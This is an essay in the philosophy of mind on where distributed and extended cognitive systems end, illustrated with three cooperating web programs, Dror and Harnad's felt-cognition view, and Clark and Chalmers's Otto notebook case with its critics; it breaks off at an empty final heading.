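# Internal and external data in distributed cognitive systems, and where such systems end

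## What makes a datum internal or external to a system

Cognitive scientists usually start an explanation by separating the system they are studying from its surroundings. They count a person's memories as internal, for example, and the sounds that reach the person as external. The separation is harder to make when several agents work together and pass data to one another, as an airliner's crew or a set of programs searching the web do. A message from one crew member to another is external to the member who receives it, but internal to the crew if the whole crew is treated as a single system. Philosophers and cognitive scientists disagree about where such distributed systems end, and about whether cognitive science should explain the whole system or its members.

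Two lines of work raised the question in the 1990s. The anthropologist Edwin Hutchins studied ships' bridges and airline cockpits and treated the whole working group, including its instruments, as a cognitive system, an approach called distributed cognition. In 1998 the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued for extended cognition, the thesis that an individual's cognitive processes sometimes include things outside the body. The two are easy to confuse, but Blomberg points out in *Do socio-technical systems cognise?* that Clark and Chalmers still build their systems around one organism, whereas Hutchins's cases often have no single organism in control. In *Offloading Cognition onto Cognitive Technology*, Dror and Harnad (2008) considered software agents that crawl the web and concluded that any line between internal and external data would be arbitrary in that case.

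### Three programs and one web page

A small version of that case shows the difficulty. Program A collects web pages, program B summarises them, and program C uses the summaries to answer a user's question. The datum in question is one web page at the moment A passes it to B.

The web page is a datum, which is one item of information that a system stores, produces or receives. Each program is an agent, which is anything that takes inputs, has its own states and produces outputs. People and animals are also agents in this sense. An agent's state is everything about it at a given moment that affects what it will do next. The state of A includes the list of addresses it still has to visit.

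Lynch and Tuttle (1988), in *An Introduction to Input/Output Automata*, model programs that run concurrently and classify each program's actions by who controls them. The program determines when it performs an output or an internal action, while its environment determines when an input occurs, and the program cannot block it. In their running example, a customer pushes a button on a vending machine. The push is a single event that both perform at once, as an output of the customer and an input to the machine. Similarly, A's sending and B's receiving are a single event under two descriptions.

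Whether the web page is internal or external also depends on the boundary, the division between what belongs to a system and what belongs to its environment. Three programs can form seven groupings, each with its own boundary.

| Grouping | Sender (A) inside? | Receiver (B) inside? | The web page is |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | no | an output |
| B | no | yes | an input |
| C | no | no | none of these |
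| AB | yes | yes | internal |
| AC | yes | no | an output |
| BC | no | yes | an input |
| ABC | yes | yes | internal |

The label depends on whether the grouping contains the sender and whether it contains the receiver. With n agents, the other n − 2 may each be in or out of a grouping without affecting the label. So there are 2^(n−2) groupings for which the datum is internal, 2^(n−2) for which it is an output and 2^(n−2) for which it is an input. For the remaining 2^(n−2) − 1 it is none of these; the subtraction removes the empty grouping, which is not a system. The four counts add up to 2^n − 1, the number of non-empty groupings. With ten agents, they are 256, 256, 256 and 255. A majority of groupings therefore cannot decide the label, since each label holds for about a quarter of them however many agents there are.

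The table leaves out two things, the first of which is time. A moment earlier, A fetched the web page from a server, and in that transfer the page was an input to A and to every grouping in the table that contains A. A moment later, B holds a copy as part of its state. A label therefore applies to a datum in a particular transfer, and the same text can receive several labels within a second or two.

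The other is the possibility of a third party. Suppose that C receives the web page along with B. The grouping AB then contains both ends of one transfer, and yet the page also leaves AB. Attie and Lynch (2016), in *Dynamic Input/Output Automata*, have a rule for joining two programs that deals with this. If the programs have inputs in and in′, outputs out and out′, and internal actions int and int′, the pair has:

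- inputs: (in ∪ in′) − (out ∪ out′)
- outputs: out ∪ out′
- internal actions: int ∪ int′

When A and B are combined in this way, passing the page is no longer an input, because A supplies what B takes in, but it is still an output. It becomes internal only when the modeller performs a further operation, which Attie and Lynch call hiding, that turns chosen outputs into internal actions. No other program may share an action that is internal to the pair, so after hiding, C can no longer receive the page. This is stricter than everyday usage, and it seems right. A datum is wholly internal to a grouping when both ends of the transfer lie inside and nothing outside receives it. The table assumes that C gets only the summary.

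### Location, membership, access and mind

The word "internal" is used to classify transfers, but in arguments about minds and groups it can also refer to where a datum is, which system it is part of, who can use it, or whose mental state it is. Writers often confuse these four questions, and answering one rarely answers another.

Physical location does not determine whether something is part of a system. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning (the study of programs that learn by trial and error from numerical rewards), places a robot's motors and sensors outside the learning agent, even though they are inside the robot's casing. The textbook counts anything an agent cannot change at will as part of its environment. Dror and Harnad imagine the reverse case, in which parts of someone's brain are moved out of the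 skull and linked to the rest by wireless. On their view, those parts would still belong to that person's body. Hollan, Hutchins and Kirsh (2000), in *Distributed Cognition*, hold as a principle that the boundaries of a cognitive process depend on how its elements function together, wherever they are.

Access to a datum is also distinct from membership in a system. Program C belongs to the grouping ABC but never receives the web page. The person who wrote the page can read it at any time but belongs to none of the seven groupings. In *How a Cockpit Remembers Its Speeds*, Hutchins describes a change in access that leaves membership the same. Before landing, a pilot finds the card that lists the safe speeds for the aircraft's weight and posts it where both pilots can see it. The card was already in the cockpit and outside both pilots' heads, so posting it changes only who can read the speeds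 at a glance. Knowing about a thing does not make it internal to the knower either. Sutton and Barto draw the agent's boundary at the limit of its control, and they remark that a person may understand exactly how a Rubik's cube works and still be unable to solve it.

A datum can be internal to a system without being a mental state of that system. Dror and Harnad use "mental state" for a felt state, one that it feels like something to be in. In that sense, the table has no bearing on minds, and the web page is internal to ABC whether or not ABC feels anything. The distinction also matters when "mental state" is used more loosely. Blomberg reports the philosopher Ronald Giere's view of a navigation team that repeatedly works out its ship's position. Giere counts the team and its instruments as a cognitive system because together they produce knowledge, but he holds that the knowledge itself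 is in the head of the person who plots the position, not on the chart or spread through the team. On this view, the team can count as a system without knowing where the ship is.

Dror and Harnad's example of a telephone number on a slip of paper shows how easily the four questions are confused. The paper is in its owner's pocket, and the owner or anyone else who picks it up can read it. Neither where the paper is nor who can read it determines whether it is part of a system that includes its owner, or whether the number on it is part of the owner's state of knowing the number. The dispute over extended cognition is about these last two questions, not about where the paper is.

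A study's unit of analysis is the system it sets out to explain. Including things outside a person in that unit does not imply that the person's mind extends into them, though the two claims can be confused. Blomberg distinguishes them by drawing on the philosopher Robert Rupert, who holds that cognition stays inside the organism but depends heavily on props and devices around it. Someone who agrees with Rupert still has good reason to study the person and the props together, since the person's thinking makes little sense without them, but need not accept that any thinking happens in the props.

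### Relative and arbitrary

The three programs show that whether a datum is internal depends on the system chosen. The web page, for example, is internal to AB but is input to B, so we can't label it without naming a system.

To call the choice of system arbitrary is to make a separate and much stronger claim, that there is no good reason to prefer one S to another. The function L does not imply this. Whether the house is on the left depends on the walker's direction, but walkers generally have a reason for going the way they go. Arbitrariness follows from relativity only with the further premise that nothing in the world, and nothing in the purposes of the people studying it, favours any of the candidate systems.

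It would be a mistake to conclude that relativity is trivial. It applies to changes as well as to data, and there it has practical consequences. Malenfant (2026), in *Reinforcing the World's Edge*, considers several learning agents in a shared game whose rules never change. The rules give the probability P(s′ | s, a, b) of moving from situation s to situation s′ when one agent does a and the others do b. For that one agent, the others are part of the environment, and what it faces in round e of the game is

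P_e(s′ | s, a) = Σ_b P(s′ | s, a, b) · π_e(b | s),

where π_e(b | s) is the probability that the others do b in that round. P stays the same from round to round. But the others learn, so π_e changes, and P_e changes with it. If B starts to favour short web pages, the change is internal to ABC; for A the world has shifted, and a habit of collecting long pages that used to pay may stop paying. Malenfant proves that the one-agent description loses nothing about that agent's prospects. So long as the others keep their policies fixed within a round, it gives the same probabilities for what happens to the agent, and the same expected reward, as the description of the whole game. Two observers who disagree about whether the change was internal need not disagree about a single event.

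Showing that a boundary is relative to something does not show that it is arbitrary. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) argues that a system's agency, its capacity to steer outcomes toward a goal, is relative to a reference frame, which includes a boundary. The paper also calls the commitments that make up the frame arbitrary, but its examples support only the claim of relativity. In one, taken from the physicist Niels Bohr, a person holds a stick that may count as part of what acts and observes, depending on the activity. Because the activity makes the difference, the example is little evidence that the choice is arbitrary. The paper leaves open which principles should guide the choice of frame, and mentions predictive or explanatory power as a possible principle. If that principle or a similar one holds up, agency will still be relative to a frame, but the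 frame will not be arbitrary.

The most obvious reasons for drawing the boundary in one place rather than another come from our purposes. An engineer who wants to know why the summaries are poor will look at B, or at AB in case A is fetching the wrong material. Someone who wants to know whether users get correct answers will look at ABC. It is hard to think of a question for which AC would be the natural unit, since A and C exchange nothing except through B. Sutton and Barto similarly hold that the boundary can go in different places for different purposes, and that choosing a specific task settles where it goes. Even so, they include an exercise about driving a car, in which the driver's actions could be muscle twitches, movements of the pedals and wheel, the turning force on the tires, or choices of where to go. They ask whether there is any fundamental reason to prefer one of these or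 whether it is a free choice.

Others hope for a boundary that does not depend on anyone's purposes. *When is an action caused from within?* (2019), a study of simulated creatures, treats a predefined set of elements as the agent, but acknowledges that a deeper account would need a way to identify those elements. It suggests looking for causal borders that a system defines and maintains for itself. Opinions also vary within distributed cognition. Hollan and colleagues write that the skin of the individual is sometimes exactly the right boundary and sometimes includes too much or too little, which makes sense only if a boundary can be wrong. Mark Perry, whom Blomberg cites, regards the boundaries of such systems as "artificially defined".

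A reason that rules out AC would refute the claim of arbitrariness even if it left AB and ABC equally good, because some choices of system would then be better than others. Defending the claim is harder, because it requires showing that every such reason fails, including those based on what an investigator wants to know.

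## The view that the line between internal and external is arbitrary

Dror and Harnad start with ordinary objects, where they expect readers to agree that the choice of boundary is trivial, then move on to living things and finally to programs on the web. They do not go through the reasons an investigator might have for preferring one system to another. Their remark about internal and external data takes up only a few sentences and is easy to misread without the surrounding argument.

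### From a toaster to the planet

The argument starts from the physical fact that nothing is causally isolated. A chair presses on the ground, which is part of a planet orbiting the sun. A description of the chair's state therefore covers one part of the state of the universe, and could have covered a larger part. In this sense, even a toaster's state includes events near the star Alpha Centauri. Dror and Harnad set this sense aside because the question of whether thinking extends beyond the head is not about distant stars.

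We can describe a single state of toasting that includes both the toaster and the bread, or two states, with the toaster acting on the bread. The bread turns brown under either description, and Dror and Harnad consider this choice arbitrary too, and hence trivial.

They then ask whether autonomy could separate one system from another. They roughly define a system as autonomous if it can do what it does "on its own". A toaster can brown bread on its own, but only after someone plugs it in, loads it and presses the switch. Some of its parts can work outside it, and the toaster may itself be part of a machine that butters, fills and wraps sandwiches. Autonomy therefore comes in degrees, and autonomous systems can contain other autonomous systems, so looking for them yields several candidates of different sizes.

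A few years earlier, Harnad (2005) had put more weight on autonomy in *Distributed Processes, Distributed Cognizers and Collaborative Cognition*. He imagines a contraption in which toast pops up and hits a bell, which sets off a lead ball, which squeezes toothpaste onto an electric brush. He asks whether this is a toaster or a toothbrush, and how many machines there are. He thinks the question is not hopeless, because a single machine has to turn its input into its output without outside help. But someone must first decide what counts as input and what counts as help, so autonomy can settle where a system ends only once we know what the system is supposed to do. The electricity that heats the toaster could count as input or as help, and so could program B's summaries in the three-program example, if we wanted to know whether A and C form a machine.

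Dror and Harnad draw a longer series of cases from living things. Single-celled amoebae that meet in a certain chemical gradient merge into a slime mould, which is itself an organism, although the amoebae in it remain alive. Human bodies likewise consist of living cells. Some writers also treat an ant colony as an organism, or a species, or Gaia, James Lovelock's name for the Earth regarded as one living thing. With each step, the parts are farther apart and interact more loosely. Dror and Harnad say that by the end the criteria for an organism look as arbitrary as those that extended the state of a chair across the universe, and people can combine things into organisms "according to taste".

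They apply this to only part of the series, because they think we can agree about what counts as one organism up to the level of continuous multicellular bodies. Some fungi spread underground over more than 2,000 acres. Their mushrooms look like separate organisms, but they are all connected, so each fungus is a single organism. DNA also helps show whether two pieces of tissue come from the same body, but genetic relatedness is a matter of degree, which gives some support to those who argue that there are larger organisms.

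I doubt the series supports a claim of arbitrariness.

If the parts become less tightly coupled from the clear cases to the doubtful ones, then tight coupling is a reason to prefer some boundaries to others, though that reason weakens by degrees. Similarly, a mountain has no exact edge, but it would still be a mistake to place its summit in the next valley.

### Programs that crawl the web

Dror and Harnad call software agents "cognitive" toasters. The agents take in information as a toaster takes in bread, and they produce results that we would attribute to thinking if they came from a person. Some work alone, and others form communities that crawl the web and compute on data held in many places. Dror and Harnad write that for these communities "the question of whether a datum is internal or external becomes arbitrary". One agent's output may be another's input, and in any case they count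 every agent, with all its inputs and outputs, as part of the distributed system. They see little use in asking "which is the bread and which is the toaster".

The first reason is that a datum is internal or external only relative to a system. This is already true of three programs and one web page, and it does not make the distinction arbitrary. The second reason depends on treating the whole as the system, but then a datum that passes between two agents is definitely internal. Dror and Harnad's only ground for favouring neither the whole nor the agents is that they judge the distinction to be of little use.

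Two years earlier, Harnad and Dror had described a case in which such a distinction is very useful. In *Distributed Cognition: Cognizing, Autonomy and the Turing Test* (2006), they argue that someone testing how well a furnace controls temperature cannot count the house as part of the furnace, because the house supplies the conditions the furnace has to respond to. They compare doing so to making an exam's answers part of the exam. They were arguing against the idea that a thinker's surroundings are part of the thinker, but the point also holds for programs. Someone testing a summarising program has to keep the pages it receives separate from the program. The choice of boundary is therefore arbitrary only for people who aren't asking what a particular part can do.

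Dror and Harnad also leave open whether a community of software agents thinks. Right after the passage about data, they ask whether such systems are thinking or only doing something that takes thinking when people do it. The question seems to them as undecidable as whether Gaia is really alive.

### Headaches in Congress

If people's minds were simply systems of this kind, their limits would be just as arbitrary. To avoid this result, Dror and Harnad tie cognition to felt states. They call anything that thinks, knows or understands a cognizer, and they hold that only something that can feel is a cognizer.

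They reach this conclusion by asking what would follow from the alternative. Suppose "cognition" means only the ability to do the kinds of things people do, and whatever mechanisms produce that ability. The mechanisms could then include a slip of paper, a library, the web and other people's brains. Cognitive states would be merely functional states, identified by what they do, and the word "cognitive" would be unnecessary. It would also be an unexplained coincidence that every state people used to call cognitive was felt.

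Dror and Harnad use conjoined twins as their main evidence that minds matter more than bodies when we count thinkers. People willing to consider an ant colony one organism would never say the same of conjoined twins, however much of their bodies the twins share, because the twins have two minds. Dror and Harnad then consider the extreme case of twins who share every body part. Both minds are present at once and can talk to each other, unlike those in multiple personality disorder, which alternate. Biologists might call these twins one organism, but they would still be two cognizers, whereas a baby born with extra limbs is only one.

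Dror and Harnad test larger groups by asking whether the group could have a migraine. The migraine stands for any feeling, including what it feels like to see a chair or to remember the product of seven and nine. When a problem is a "headache" for the US Congress, its N members have at most N headaches, and Congress itself feels none. Harnad made the same point about the directors of a company in 2005. Dror and Harnad conclude that cognition cannot spread more widely than a head, provided that cognitive states are mental states.

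Harnad has since argued on his blog, in an exchange that appears with *K-Selection, Life History, and the Evolution of Empathy*, that seeing, believing, thinking and knowing are felt even when they are neither pleasant nor unpleasant. This answers the possible objection that a headache is a poor model for thought because knowing that seven nines are sixty-three hardly feels like anything. On another page, *Doing and Feeling*, which includes the exchange "Turing 1950 in 2025", he rejects the philosopher Ned Block's distinction between two kinds of consciousness and recognises only the felt kind. A burglar alarm or a chatbot may monitor its own internal states, but in his view this monitoring is no more a mental state than most other physical states are.

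Functionalists reject the premise, since they hold that a state is a memory or a belief because of the role it plays, whatever it is made of. *In Defense of Extended Functionalism* (Wheeler, 2010) combines this view with the thesis of extended cognition. A functionalist can agree that Congress never has a headache and still hold that Congress knows or decides things. The headache example will not persuade them, because we ordinarily identify a headache by how it feels, and the dispute is about whether the same is true of knowledge. Dror and Harnad themselves ask whether their test settles the question of distributed cognition or assumes the answer.

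Their warning that unfelt cognition would include every functional state is also overstated. A functionalist can require a belief to respond to evidence, combine with other beliefs and guide action. A toaster has no state that does all this. Some cases would be borderline, but the definition would still exclude many others.

### A wider body and a group of robots

Dror and Harnad qualify the claim that cognition stays within the head by imagining a robot that passes a strong form of the Turing Test. It can do everything a person can do, and other people cannot tell its performance from a person's. They think such a robot would almost certainly have feelings. If some of its machinery sat outside its casing and communicated with the rest by radio, its cognition would extend across space, and it could even have a distributed migraine. But Dror and Harnad regard this as a wider body with a single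 mind, whose states all remain within that body. Harnad's 2005 paper adds a test for a person with an artificial extension to the brain. If the person's headache disappears when either the brain or the extension stops working, both were part of the headache.

Telescopes, cars and libraries do not widen the body in this way. They supply input or carry output, and only the points where they touch the body belong to the user's cognitive state. Dror and Harnad accept that a driver squeezing a large car through a gap may feel as wide as the car. They count this as a real change in the driver's mental state but place the mechanism that produces it inside the driver's skin.

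The trouble is that the robot's body no longer ends at its skin or casing, and seems to include whatever works together to produce the robot's mental states. On that definition, cognition can never be wider than the body, whatever cognition involves, so the claim gives us no information about telescopes or libraries. Harnad's check does not help much either, because a headache also disappears if the heart stops, and that does not show that the heart is part of the headache.

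Several such robots working together would be several cognizers. Harnad reserves the term "distributed cognition" for thought that a group has as a group, which rules out several cases. Two people talking are having a conversation. People or robots that use computers to gather data or write a text together are collaborating. If a team of people controls a robot remotely, the people do the thinking and the robot has not passed the test. If a set of computers controls the robot and the whole arrangement feels, there is one thinker, because none of the computers was a thinker itself. In his view, a group of thinkers would have thoughts of its own only if the group itself could feel something, such as a headache.

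Harnad considers this highly improbable, though he points out that living cells do make up living animals. Harnad and Dror say that a group mind could in principle emerge from people as a slime mould does from amoebae, but they see no sign of this happening. They compare a group of thinkers to a string quartet. The quartet cannot read music, though its violinist can, because it is just four performers playing together. They also ask what a Turing Test for a group would be. A robot has to match an ordinary person, but there is no undisputed example of a thinking group for another group to match. They concede that such questions may not be decisive, and this one is not, because without a standard for recognising a thinking group we could fail to recognise one that exists.

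Harnad objects to group minds, but he allows that a whole system can understand what its parts do not, so long as the system does more than manipulate symbols. He discusses this in French course notes on John Searle's Chinese room, which also appear with *K-Selection, Life History, and the Evolution of Empathy*. In Searle's thought experiment, a man who knows no Chinese answers questions in Chinese by following rules for manipulating the symbols. Some critics replied that the whole room understands Chinese even though the man does not. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rules and work in his head, and he would still not understand Chinese. Harnad accepts this answer.

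### Retrieving "sixty-three"

The hardest problem for the view comes from ordinary remembering. When you ask yourself what seven times nine is, "sixty-three" comes to mind, and you are conscious of thinking the number but not of the process that found it. Or you try to remember who wrote "Tell me not in mournful numbers" and give up. The next morning "Longfellow" comes to mind, although you may have been asleep when your brain retrieved it. If you had used a search engine instead, you would also have been conscious of the name but not of the process that found it.

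Dror and Harnad raise this problem for their own view and add further cases: a child who has never learned the multiplication tables and always uses a computer, a book that indexes poems by their first lines, and a friend who knows the answer. If the brain's unfelt search is part of cognition, something other than feeling must make it so. Otherwise, much of what cognitive scientists try to explain is not cognition.

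Their reply starts from breathing. We usually breathe without thinking about it, and Dror and Harnad call such functions vegetative rather than cognitive. A capacity is cognitive, to a first approximation, if we are normally conscious while we exercise it, even though we are not conscious of how it works. So remembering is cognitive, but the brain process that finds the answer is no more a mental state than the one that regulates breathing. (In "Turing 1950 in 2025", Harnad says that the boundary between cognitive and vegetative functions is fuzzy.)

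They also ask who would be the cognizer of a state spread over a brain, a server and a library book. If nobody is, the state is a thought without a thinker, which they liken to a migraine that no one experiences. They therefore take the person using the technology to be the cognizer, and treat what the technology delivers as input to that person.

Harnad (2005) similarly distinguishes a thought from the processes that generate it. Any number of those processes can be unfelt, but in his view the thought itself must be felt. Suppose a brain scan shows the activity that normally goes with thinking that the cat is on the mat, while you are thinking about nothing in particular. Harnad would say that you are not having that thought, and that the scan has picked up a brain process.

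This explains why neither the brain's search nor the search engine's is itself a thought, but not why the brain's search belongs to the mechanism behind the thought while the search engine's only supplies input. Harnad says that a thought about Venus could logically depend on a physical process that includes both the thinker's head and Venus, but that this is about as probable as telekinesis. A search engine, however, affects the user by ordinary physical means, through cables and a screen. Its answer does arrive through the eyes, while the brain's does not, but that is a difference in the route the answer takes. Dror and Harnad acknowledge that retrieving a word from memory and retrieving it through Google feel "much the same to us", so the two cannot be separated by how they feel.

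They state in the overview at the start of their chapter that only the points of contact with the body belong to a person's cognitive state. They then ask whether the unconscious mechanism of thinking could include Google, Wikipedia, software agents and other people's heads, and leave the question to the reader. The first statement is their view, but by asking the question they in effect admit that their argument from feeling does not establish it.

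One way to treat the brain and the search engine alike is to exclude what either one stores from the mind. Gertler (2007), in *Overextending the mind?*, defends much of Clark and Chalmers's case for extended cognition, including the claim that written records can play a role like that of stored memories. But Gertler denies that beliefs a person holds without currently thinking about them are mental states. The mind then consists only of present thoughts and experiences, and "sixty-three" is outside it until the person thinks of it, wherever it was stored. This view is consistent, but it implies that nothing a person knows is part of their mind during dreamless sleep.

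If feeling does not put the boundary at the skin, Harnad needs another reason to put it there, and he gave one in a dispute over the 2006 paper. Kravchenko, in *Whence the autonomy?* (2007), argued that cognition is distributed because it is a function of living systems in constant interaction with their environments. Harnad, in *Maturana's Autopoietic Hermeneutics Versus Turing's Causal Methodology for Explaining Cognition*, conceded that "in the brain" may be too narrow, since single-celled organisms have no brains. But he still held that a cognizer ends at its sensory and motor surfaces, because a wider view does not specify what cognitive science has to explain or what would count as success. Taking the individual as the unit at least gives researchers the definite problem of explaining how it can do what it does.

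That is a good reason for studying individuals, but it depends on what an investigator wants to explain. Someone who wants to know how an airliner's crew keeps to safe speeds also has a definite problem, and could defend a wider boundary for the same reason.

### Applying the test

Even if feeling is the right criterion, nobody can check directly whether anything else feels. This is the problem of other minds, which Dror and Harnad call insoluble. In practice we judge by how closely something resembles us in appearance and behaviour, and we make mistakes in both directions. Children think that a tree feels a kick, and Dror and Harnad allow that adults, who are confident that Gaia feels nothing, could be wrong.

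An unanswerable question is different from an arbitrary one. If Gaia either feels something or does not, there is a fact about it that no choice of description can change, even if nobody can discover it. Whether the bread is part of the toaster's state does depend on how we choose to describe the system. Dror and Harnad blur this difference when they say that whether software agents think is as undecidable as whether Gaia is alive. They had argued that the criteria for calling Gaia an organism are arbitrary, but on their own view, whether the agents think depends on whether there is feeling, which is a matter of fact.

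Harnad still relies on the same kind of judgement. In June 2026 he published an exchange with two chatbots, *A mortal, brainstorming with two superhuman LLMs*, in which he says he is as confident that such programs do not feel as he is that people and most animals do. He attributes this confidence to empathy, which he calls fallible, and does not claim to have solved the problem of other minds. He adds that humans never evolved protection against being fooled, because until now they had met nothing else that could converse even remotely like a human. Empathy may just as easily miss feeling where it exists. People feel it for individual bodies that behave somewhat like their own, so their lack of empathy for an ant colony or a legislature is weak evidence that the colony or legislature does not feel.

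The migraine test is also too narrow to answer the original question about data, because it only counts cognizers. Applied to Congress, it gives a count of at most N, but it does not settle whether a draft bill that one member hands to another is internal to Congress. If the three programs feel nothing, the count is zero, and the test does not classify the web page as internal or external.

Dror and Harnad need a further premise to classify data as internal or external: that a cognizer ends at its sensory and motor surfaces. A spoken sentence is then the speaker's output and the listener's input, and is internal to neither. The two premises are usually compatible because each body has one mind. The twins who share every body part are an exception, because they have two minds but one set of surfaces. A telephone number held in their shared brain is inside those surfaces, but if only one twin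 can recall it, we cannot use the surfaces to determine whose memory it is. If we go by feeling, the number belongs to that twin while she is thinking of it, and to neither twin the rest of the time.

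## Views that start from a single organism

Dror and Harnad's argument relies on the premise that a cognizer ends at its sensory and motor surfaces. Clark and Chalmers (1998) reject this premise in *The Extended Mind* and argue that a notebook can be part of a person's memory. In *What Is a Cognitive System?*, Rupert (2019) thinks most people's cognitive systems do stop at the skin, but he tries to derive this from how a system's parts work together. The two sides disagree about tools, but both start with one person and ask what else belongs to that person's cognitive system.

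### Otto's notebook

In the computer game Tetris, players fit falling shapes into slots. They can turn a shape in their imagination or press a button that turns it on the screen. Clark and Chalmers cite measurements by David Kirsh and Paul Maglio, who found that a quarter turn takes about one second in the imagination and about 0.3 seconds with the button, including the time needed to select it. Players press the button to find out whether a shape will fit as well as to move it into place. Clark and Chalmers then imagine a future player with a brain implant that turns shapes as fast as the button does. They expect readers to count the implant's rotations as cognition, and they find no difference between the implant and the button except that the implant is inside the skull.

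They generalise this into what philosophers now call the parity principle. If part of the world works in a way that we would readily accept as cognitive if it happened in someone's head, then that part of the world is part of the cognitive process. They grant that consciousness probably does not extend outside the head in these cases. But memory retrieval is unconscious too, and cognitive scientists study it as cognition. The same fact troubled Dror and Harnad when they considered how "sixty-three" comes to mind.

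The best-known example concerns belief. Inga hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street, and goes there. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes what he learns in a notebook he always carries. He hears about the exhibition, looks up the address and goes to 53rd Street. We would ordinarily say that Inga believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before she recalled it. Clark and Chalmers say that Otto also believed it before he looked it up, because the notebook entry does for him what a stored memory does for her. A twin of Otto, identical from the skin inwards, who had written "51st Street" by mistake would have a different belief and walk to a different place.

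Clark and Chalmers reject the view that Otto believes only that the address is in his notebook. They argue that this view adds a pointless step to the explanation of nearly everything Otto does, as it would if we explained Inga's actions by her beliefs about her memory. But the extra step is sometimes needed. If Otto leaves the notebook on a bus, he goes back for it because he believes the addresses are in it, a situation Inga never faces with her memory.

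Clark and Chalmers consider several other differences between Otto and Inga and find them all shallow. Someone could steal Otto's notebook, but a surgeon could also damage Inga's brain. Otto cannot read his notebook in the shower, but a belief can be temporarily out of reach without being lost, as Inga's are when she sleeps. Otto also has to use his eyes, which bears on what counts as external data, since Dror and Harnad would call what he reads input. Clark and Chalmers reply that this assumes the boundary in dispute, because if Otto's brain and notebook form one system, reading an entry only moves information within it.

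They list four features that make Otto a clear case:

- He rarely acts without consulting the notebook when its contents are relevant.
- He can get at the information without difficulty.
- He accepts what he finds there automatically.
- He consciously accepted the information at some point in the past, and it is in the notebook for that reason.

Clark and Chalmers consider the first three conditions crucial but have doubts about the last, since people may pick up ordinary beliefs without ever consciously accepting them. In 1998 they expected the internet to fail several of the conditions for most people, except perhaps users who were unusually dependent on it, skilled with it and trusting. Anyone with a phone now has much of the internet within easy reach, so the difficulty lies mostly with the third condition, that the user automatically accepts what is retrieved, since a sensible user still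 checks some of it.

Another person could also do what the notebook does. Clark and Chalmers mention the basketball coach John Wooden, who rarely remembered a name and relied on his wife Nell to recognise people for him at tournaments. Similarly, a waiter might hold a regular customer's beliefs about which meals the customer likes best. The main requirements are a high degree of trust, reliance and accessibility.

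Clark and Chalmers conclude that the notebook is part of Otto himself. They think we could consistently resist this only by reducing a person to whatever is currently going through their mind, which is close to the position Gertler accepts. Clark later described human cognition as centred on the organism but not confined to it. On his view, the organism does most of the assembling and maintaining of the larger system. As Rupert describes Clark's view, this system grows and shrinks as its organic core takes up and discards resources.

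### Coupling and constitution

In *Defending the Bounds of Cognition*, Adams and Aizawa accuse defenders of extended cognition of inferring that a thing is part of a thinker's cognition because it interacts closely with the thinker. They ask, "Why did the pencil think that 2 + 2 = 4?" and suggest that Clark would have to answer that it was coupled to a mathematician. The nerve cells that make a muscle contract interact closely with it, but they are not part of it.

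The accusation fits Clark and Chalmers's discussion of Tetris better than their argument about Otto. In discussing Tetris, they move quickly from two-way interaction between a person and an object to a single cognitive system. The argument about Otto rests instead on the similarity between what the notebook does and what memory does. Adams and Maher, in *Cognitive Spread*, also deny that the main argument for the extended mind commits the fallacy, but they think its defenders still need to explain when cognition spreads across a tightly coupled system. Their own condition is that the system as a whole must take responsibility for what it does with meanings, which a crew might do more easily than a man and a notebook.

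Adams and Aizawa think that what makes a process cognitive is its own nature, and they propose two marks. The first is that a cognitive process must involve content that does not derive from a convention. A stop sign means "stop" because people have agreed that it does, whereas a thought about a tree is about a tree without anyone's agreement. The ink in Otto's notebook has its meaning only by convention. The second mark is the way the process works. Brains handle information on different principles from DVD players, radios and digital cameras, which is why none of those devices can drive a car or follow a conversation. Adams and Aizawa concede that psychology has no well-established theory of what makes something cognitive, and they present their view as one that the evidence supports and could overturn. (Some devices do now converse, so the examples have aged, though the claim about different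 principles may still be right.)

Their first mark excludes only processes that involve no underived content. This means the notebook on its own is not cognitive, but nobody had claimed that it was. The mark does not exclude the process that runs through Otto's brain and the notebook together, because that process involves the underived content in Otto's brain. Wilson and Clark make a similar point in *How to Situate Cognition* with an example from Chalmers, in which a person is a leader because of their relation to other people, who need not be leaders themselves.

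On the second mark, Wilson and Clark agree that notebooks work differently from brains, and say that this is why notebooks are useful. The parity principle was never meant to require that the two work alike. If Martian memory lacked the quirks of human memory, such as better recall of the most recent items on a list, we would still count it as memory. Wilson and Clark regard the principle as a rule of thumb for judging whether something is cognitive without considering where it is.

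They also offer an example to show that coupling does matter. A hippocampus, a part of the brain involved in memory, would not belong to someone's cognitive system if it sat in their head unconnected to the rest of the brain, but it would if it sat in a distant vat and exchanged information with the brain in the normal way. The example is convincing evidence that location does not determine what belongs to the system. But everyone already agrees that a connected hippocampus does cognitive work, so the example does not settle whether connecting a notebook would make it part of the system too. It also does not establish how much integration is enough or provide a way to find out, such as the mutual manipulability test, which requires that changing the part changes the whole activity and vice versa.

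### Everyone's telephone number

A criterion that includes Otto's notebook in his cognitive system may also include a great deal more. Rupert (2004), in *Challenges to the Hypothesis of Extended Cognition*, raised this objection, called cognitive bloat, with the example of directory enquiries. Otto can easily ring the operator, does so when he needs a number, and automatically accepts whatever number the operator gives him. The first three conditions then imply that he already believes the correct number of everyone in the directory, including people he has never heard of, which Rupert finds absurd.

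The fourth condition would avoid this result, since Otto has never consciously accepted those numbers. But conscious acceptance happens inside the organism. If nothing outside the organism counts as a belief until it has passed through an internal process, then the organism has a special status, and it is natural to say that Otto is using the notebook. Rupert points out that defenders of the extended mind can consistently accept this, because they claim only that some parts of a cognitive state lie outside the organism. He thinks accepting it leaves them little reason to prefer their description to his.

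Clark suggested elsewhere that an external resource must be personally tailored to its user. Rupert imagines King Otto ordering his subjects to compile a directory for his personal use. The directory would meet Clark's requirement, but it surely wouldn't give the king thousands of new beliefs. Requiring that the person caused the record to exist doesn't help either, because someone can create an enormous database with one keystroke. Groups raise the same problem, since a company or one of its members has the same access to the directory. Rupert notes that we have no plausible theory of what it would mean for a company to consciously accept something.

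Wilson and Clark reply in effect by making extended belief rare. They call the conditions fairly stringent and think the notebooks people actually carry are unlikely to meet them. They think temporary systems are much more common, such as the one that forms when someone takes up a pencil to do a Sudoku and dissolves when the puzzle is finished. These systems extend the person's thinking without adding to their lasting beliefs. The distinction reduces the bloat in what people believe but shifts some of it to the number of extended systems, since a person may now pass through dozens in a day. Others answer the objection by letting the task determine what belongs to the system. One could also accept that people with phones have millions of beliefs about matters they have never considered, but that would leave little difference between believing something and being able to look it up.

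### One system inside the skin

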